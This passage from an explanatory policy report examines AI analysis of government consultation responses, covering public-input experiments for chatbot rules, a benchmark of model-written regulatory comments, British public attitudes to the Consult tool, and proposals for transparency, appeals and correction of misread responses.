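| Rated it 5 or 6 | 84 people | 78 people |
| Rated it below 3 | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group found with a valid objection | 5 people | 9 people |

Neither list failed, because an objection would need support from 20 people to break the guarantee. But Fish and colleagues could test each list only against the other's five statements, while the guarantee covers every possible statement. The full method did only slightly better than asking the model for five representative statements. Abortion is also an unusually familiar subject with well-known positions. In an earlier pilot, the same team asked how far chatbots should adapt to their users, a question closer to AI policy.

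Boehmer and colleagues have since proved a version of the guarantee that allows for errors in the model's predictions and drafting. The larger the errors, the larger a group must be, or the more strongly it must prefer another statement, for the guarantee to apply. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a view held by nine people in ten gets about nine-tenths of the text. With 100 people and 100 words, the statistician's 18-word warning would need the support of 18 people.

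For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the model's. Officials would reject the model's list if any participant's statement showed that the list had failed a large enough group. This check works no matter how badly the model performs, as long as the voters are real people.

### Public input into the rules for chatbots

Two companies have used public input to write rules for their own models. These exercises are closer to AI policy than tests on topics like abortion or tariffs, though a company can ignore the result more easily than a public agency can.

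In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The team combined the statements that had broad support into a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on this list with one trained on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics and helpfulness.

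That was a research model, but in March 2024 Anthropic also added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It has since replaced that list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits named staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback. According to Fortune (2026), the company wants models to understand why they should behave in certain ways, not only follow specific rules. This approach may well produce better behavior, but it makes public influence harder to trace than when anyone could check the old list for a principle from the vote. An opinion about one passage of a long explanation can be lost in redrafting.

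For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples rather than write rules. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 requests and explained their choices. Participants did not review the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

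The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from what the Spec says.

OpenAI tried both an automated process and a researcher who read the responses to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted models to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It held some back because participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. That is a fair reason, but it means the company set limits on the public's influence after seeing the results. It never asked participants whether the final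 wording matched what they had meant.

OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can compare people's choices with the changes. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Comments written by models

For their benchmark DOCKETBench, Spangher and colleagues asked five models how the proposed rules in 558 dockets should change, and had another model judge whether the feedback matched real comments. Only 18–30% of it did, which suggests that agencies should not rely on models to predict what people would say instead of asking them.

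| Model | Its points that people also made | People's points that it also made | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21% | 27% | Government (68%) | Labor unions (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 40% | Government (65%) | Labor unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 38% | Industry (68%) | Labor unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 33% | Government (47%) | Labor unions (26%) |
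| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 35% | Government (68%) | Experts (40%) |

"Government" means public bodies that commented, such as states and cities. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the model and a commenter took the same side, counting only cases where both addressed the same point.

The low match doesn't mean the other points were wrong. More than half of the models' points were about a subject that people had raised but made an argument that none of them had made. Some of these could help an official find weaknesses in a draft, but they are not evidence of what the public thinks.

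The differences in tone would mislead an agency more. Only 5% of GPT-5 mini's points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's, while 86% suggested changing it, compared with 44%. About 60% of its points were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and 0.8% were arguments from experience, compared with 5.8%. Someone who read only the model's comments would conclude that the public broadly accepted the proposal and wanted clearer paperwork.

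Three-quarters of unions' points were about safety, compared with only 6% of the models', which helps explain the gap between them. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the legal language of a proposed rule steers a model towards the arguments of lawyers and officials. Unions' positions may also be less popular in general. According to the paper's text, human commenters also agreed least with unions, although its table shows the lowest agreement with advocacy groups, perhaps because it leaves out groups with very few comparisons.

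Telling a model to write as a union or another interest group did little to fix this. The share of its points that people had also made changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. GPT-5 covered more of what people had said when it played seven different groups (60%, up from 38%), but mostly because it wrote several times as many points. Giving it facts from comments on other rules helped more, raising its match with what people had said from 18% to 25%. The models seem to lack information about what these groups care about, and telling them to play a role can't supply it.

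None of the five models is current, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5 matched people's points no more often than the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so general improvements in models may not be enough. GPT-5 did have a smaller gap between the groups it agreed with most and least.

### What simulated respondents can replace

A simulated respondent is a model that answers as a particular kind of person, such as a 58-year-old job seeker. The results depend heavily on the task. Spangher and colleagues review earlier studies in which giving a model a demographic description moved its survey answers towards those of the real group. But surveys ask for a choice between familiar options, which is much easier than working out what a union would object to in one clause of a rule.

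The amount of information a model has about each person also matters. Fish and colleagues' predictions, which were also a kind of simulation, drew on each person's long written answers and their ratings of four other statements. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave models only one opinion by each person, though that is still more information than a label such as "job seeker, 58" contains. The models had to predict that person's ratings of a summary, and the correlation between predicted and real ratings never exceeded 0.4.

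A ministry could reasonably use simulated respondents before a consultation on hiring audits, to find confusing questions or objections that the draft doesn't address, but it should not count their answers in the consultation's totals. A thousand simulated job seekers are a thousand outputs from one model, so adding more makes a percentage look more precise without including anyone else's experience. If the model's answers don't reflect that some applicants have gone a year without an interview, generating another thousand is unlikely to help.

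## What respondents accept and what they can check

Real respondents, unlike simulated ones, can object to how a ministry handles what they wrote. Most of the detailed research on what people would accept comes from Britain, and much of it involved people who knew little about consultations.

### What the public told British researchers

In 2023 the Department for Transport was still considering whether to use AI on consultation responses, and it hired a research company to ask people what they thought. For *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), the company held three-hour workshops with 71 people in London, Newport and Glasgow. It also interviewed ten people who had recently responded to a consultation or written to a public body, and nine senior people from transport organizations.

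Workshop participants watched a demonstration of ChatGPT and heard how staff analysed consultation responses and how AI would change the work. Most were comfortable with using AI this way. They thought sorting large amounts of text suited AI, and they didn't expect a personal answer to a consultation response. They were more doubtful about letting AI draft replies to letters, because they thought those replies needed empathy.

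They also set conditions. The department should first compare the tool with human analysis of the same responses, then introduce it slowly. People should keep checking the output, and someone should be answerable for mistakes. Staff might need to handle complex cases themselves, and the department should tell the public what it was doing. Many participants suspected that "efficiency" meant job losses.

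The transport organizations had more experience with AI but worried more about this use of it. They feared that software might disregard an important point because only one respondent had made it, as could happen to the statistician's warning. They chose their words carefully and expected an official to consider them properly. Speed mattered less to them, since they blamed ministers for most delays in publishing results.

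These findings are partly out of date. At the time of the research, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and no workshop participant claimed to understand AI very well. Only five of the ten interviewees from the public had responded to a consultation.

The closest recent study, Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, is about Consult itself. In May and June 2025, Nesta, a research foundation, brought together 144 adults in 18 small groups for sessions of about three and a half hours each. By the end, 60% felt positive about the tool and 18% negative, but only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk. More than three-quarters were concerned that someone could manipulate the model, even after they had heard how the developers planned to prevent it.

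A recruitment agency found the 144 people, so they were not a random sample. The usual margin of error, about eight points for a sample this size, therefore doesn't apply to the 60%. A quarter of them came from the North East of England, which has about 4% of the British population. Nesta also worked with Consult's developers, who reviewed the videos about their tool, although an independent expert assessed it first.

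People are much warier of government AI in general. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a later Nesta survey of more than 2,000 British adults. In that survey, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. Consult probably did better because its task is narrow and participants had time to learn about it. During the sessions, the share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%. The 60% therefore shows what people may think after a careful explanation, which few respondents to a real consultation will get.

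### What "human oversight" means to them

When Nesta asked participants to pick up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight. But many people doubt governments will provide it. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across member countries in which 37% of respondents were confident that agencies using AI would keep people in charge of critical decisions and 36% were not.

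The best evidence that the human role affects acceptance comes from a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that participants saw AI in public administration as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and that they consistently rejected fully automated decisions. The effect may be weaker when AI sorts comments, which is a smaller task than making decisions.

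The Department for Transport study also tested three labels for letters drafted with AI. People much preferred the one that explained why the department had used AI and ended, "It has been fully checked by a human." They liked "Crafted using AI technology" least, because it didn't mention human review. The test only covered letters, and a ministry couldn't honestly use the preferred label on a consultation summary if nobody had read most of the responses.

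"Human oversight" can mean that an official reads every response, checks a sample, or only approves the themes and writes the report. Nesta's participants seem to have accepted checking a sample. Nesta described oversight to them using the example of an analyst labelling some responses to compare with the tool's output, and they wanted larger samples for more important decisions. The transport organizations expected more than a sample check. Neither British study gave different groups different descriptions of the human role in analysing consultations, so nobody knows how far support would fall if people learned that an official might never see their response. DSIT announced in May 2025, the month Nesta's sessions began, that major consultations would work this way.

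### Notice before people respond

Respondents can only take the human role into account if they know about it before they write. In 2025, DSIT called for evidence on an AI policy proposal, the "AI Growth Lab". Its privacy notice, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), told respondents that DSIT might use AI to analyse and summarize their answers, subject to human review for accuracy and bias. The government was more definite in January 2026. Its *Privacy Notice for Digital ID Consultation* (2026) says that the government will use generative AI for this.

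Other public bodies explain more. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Personal data* (2025) tells respondents that the ministry takes steps to remove personal data, AI drafts the themes, a policy team agrees them, and AI then matches responses to them. Transport for London began AI trials in March 2026. Its *AI Public Disclosure Statement* promises that AI will only sort responses into categories defined by its analysts, who will also do their own analysis.

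All of this is useful, but much of it is in privacy notices that few people are likely to read. A better notice would appear above the first question and might read, "A language model will sort your response into themes. Officials will read a random sample of responses, which may not include yours." Some of Nesta's participants feared that mentioning AI would put people off responding. A ministry could test this by showing the notice to a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each half finish the form, but even a drop in responses wouldn't justify hiding the method.

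### Published responses, methods and error rates

Once a consultation closes, respondents need to see what the government received. Canada published its responses without names, and Australia did something similar after its 2024 consultation on AI in high-risk settings. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 300 submissions, and most respondents agreed to publication, according to its *Published responses*. The department removed personal information where necessary. After technical problems, it invited people to get in touch if their submission was missing or incomplete.

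People also need to know what the model was told to do and which themes officials chose. British central government departments must publish a record of their algorithmic tools, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. DSIT's record for Consult names the model, explains each step and links to ThemeFinder, the public code that runs the tool's sequence of prompts. Canada disclosed far less about its prompts.

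But the record covers the tool, not any particular consultation. If officials deleted a theme about employers relying on the same few systems, the statistician couldn't learn that from the record. Nesta recommended that departments document how they decided on themes, and Consult's developers accepted the recommendation. Publishing that documentation with the original and final lists of themes would let respondents see what officials had removed. In the United States, a court might require some of this if someone challenges a rule. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, lists an AI tool's prompts and the checks staff made on its output among the things an agency may then have to explain.

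Error rates are the least developed part of what respondents can check. DSIT reports that Consult matched a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while two human labellers matched them 70–73% of the time. These figures help a department choose a tool, but a reader of a consultation report needs an error rate for each theme. For a rare argument, the report could give the number of responses the model tagged, the number staff confirmed and a range for the true share. The published results of the Scottish trial of Consult came close to this, with counts for one question from before and after officials' review.

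### Following one sentence back to the responses

Several tools let readers move from a summary to the comments behind it. AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* describes a free tool that extracts arguments from responses and groups them on a map, where readers can open a group to see its arguments. One published map covers priorities for deploying AI. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents discussed the area's future on Polis in 2025. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains how the Google unit's software turned their statements into an interactive public report. The software summarizes each subtopic and then writes an overview from those summaries, so a reader who doubts a sentence in the overview has to trace it back through two steps.

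Bertaglia and colleagues' pipeline attaches a real quote to every topic, but one quote can't show how many people made a point. A sentence that attributes a point to seven people needs links to all seven responses. Respondents also need links from their own response to every sentence that relies on it, because links from the summary don't help someone whose argument it leaves out.

Suppose the ministry's draft summary of the ten responses on hiring audits includes this sentence: "Seven of ten respondents supported audits because they would make hiring fairer." Its links lead to these passages:

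| Response | Words behind the claim | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | "Hiring software discriminates. Make audits compulsory." | Yes, in three copies of one text |
| 4 | "Someone independent should check how it treats disabled people." | Yes |
| 8 | "Audit them, and give every rejected applicant an explanation." | Only in part, since it gives no reason for the audits |
| 9 | "Yes. People should also know when software has judged them." | Only in part, for the same reason |
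| 10 | "Anyone those systems misjudge will find every door shut." | No, it describes a harm that audits might cause |

The sentence is false, even though every quote is genuine and every theme label is defensible. The model had put all seven responses under "fairness to applicants", and whoever wrote the sentence treated that theme as support for audits.

### How the statistician could object

The ministry could have issued the statistician a receipt number when response 10 was submitted. Entering the number on the consultation website would bring up the response, its theme, the model's generated reason for that theme, and the sentence about the seven supporters. Consult already produces a reason for each theme it assigns, so the main change would be to show that reason to respondents as well as officials.

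The statistician would then select the sentence, mark it as a misreading and point to the words the summary left out: "Employers will all buy the few systems that pass." An official who hadn't written the summary would compare the sentence with those words. Here the objection is clearly right, and the corrected text might read, "Six of ten respondents supported audits, three of them using the same letter. One warned that employers would all buy the few systems that pass, which could shut out anyone those systems misjudge."

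The ministry would publish the correction with its date, and staff would look for the same mistake in other responses under that theme. If the official rejected the objection, the statistician would get a reason. The procedure would cover only misreadings, not new arguments or complaints about the policy, and it would have to finish before ministers decided.

No British tool seems to offer respondents a way to appeal. DSIT states that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department. That reasoning is weak because a wrong label can keep an argument from reaching the person who decides. According to the Open Government Partnership, British officials considered adding appeal mechanisms to the transparency standard but thought it inappropriate during the standard's pilot.

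Data protection law may not give respondents a way to correct how their responses are interpreted either. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government tells respondents that they can have their personal data corrected, but says this section of its notice doesn't cover the rest of what they wrote. The closest example of such a process is Australia's invitation to report missing submissions, though it concerns what the department published rather than how anyone interpreted it.

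Few people will check a summary unless asked, so a ministry could also send the draft to a random sample of respondents and ask how well it reflects their views. The ratings collected for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* show that this is practical, although participants rated summaries of other people's opinions. Low ratings from people with unusual views would show officials where to look for problems in the draft. A random sample would probably miss the statistician, so respondents outside it should be able to object too.

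### A reply that says what changed

An accurate summary still doesn't tell respondents whether their comments made any difference. In the OECD survey, only 32% thought their government was likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. All three governments published comments, but the paper found that officials were not responsive to them and had not created a feedback loop. None of the consultations drew more than 510 responses, so the volume of comments is unlikely to be the reason.

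US agencies already answer significant comments in the preamble to a final rule, and governments could do the same voluntarily for an AI strategy. The government would respond to each main argument, including rare ones, by explaining what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. In the invented case, the ministry might keep compulsory audits but promise to publish each year how many employers rely on the same system. The statistician might think this inadequate, but would know that someone had understood the warning.

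### Privacy, manipulation and cost

Publishing responses can expose the people who wrote them, as the job details and personal stories in Canada's dataset showed. But governments can publish only part of what they receive. In an earlier Australian consultation on AI, the government published 447 of 510 submissions and kept the rest confidential, according to Aaronson and Moreno. In the American consultation, 81 of the 241 individuals commented anonymously. A receipt number would also let the 58-year-old check the full text of response 3 while the public saw a version without the sentence about age.

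Removing personal details too early can also harm respondents. In its AI Growth Lab notice, DSIT tells people that it will delete personal data they enter in free-text answers, but also that its AI analysis may include personal information they disclose. These statements seem to conflict. If staff deleted the sentence about being 58 before anyone read it, the department would lose the only detail that distinguished response 3 from the form letter.

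Published prompts could help someone manipulate a summary. Anyone can run ThemeFinder and test which wording creates a theme or pushes another out. Nesta's participants were right to worry about manipulation, and Consult's developers promised to have testers attack the tool. Still, none of the comment floods described earlier depended on knowing an agency's prompts. Keeping prompts secret also offers little protection, because an attacker can easily guess that the model has to list themes. A department that changes its prompts for one consultation could publish them after the consultation closes. This would limit attackers' chances to rehearse and still let people check the prompts later.

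Cost is a weaker objection. Consult's developers told Nesta that the model's charges for one recent consultation were less than £240. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that analysis by the older methods can cost up to £100,000 per consultation. The £240 excludes staff time, but the difference leaves plenty of money for checking. If 1% of respondents to a consultation the size of Canada's reported a misreading, and each report took 20 minutes to review, one official could review them all in about five days. That would cost roughly £1,300 at the rates DSIT uses to estimate its savings.

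Removing personal details would probably cost more. A campaign could also send thousands of objections at once, although staff could group identical ones. According to the OECD, Australia removed identifying details and let respondents opt out in its AI consultation, and the costs were hard to predict. The objection period need not add much delay. Canada waited a long time for its strategy, and respondents could have checked a draft summary in two weeks of that time.
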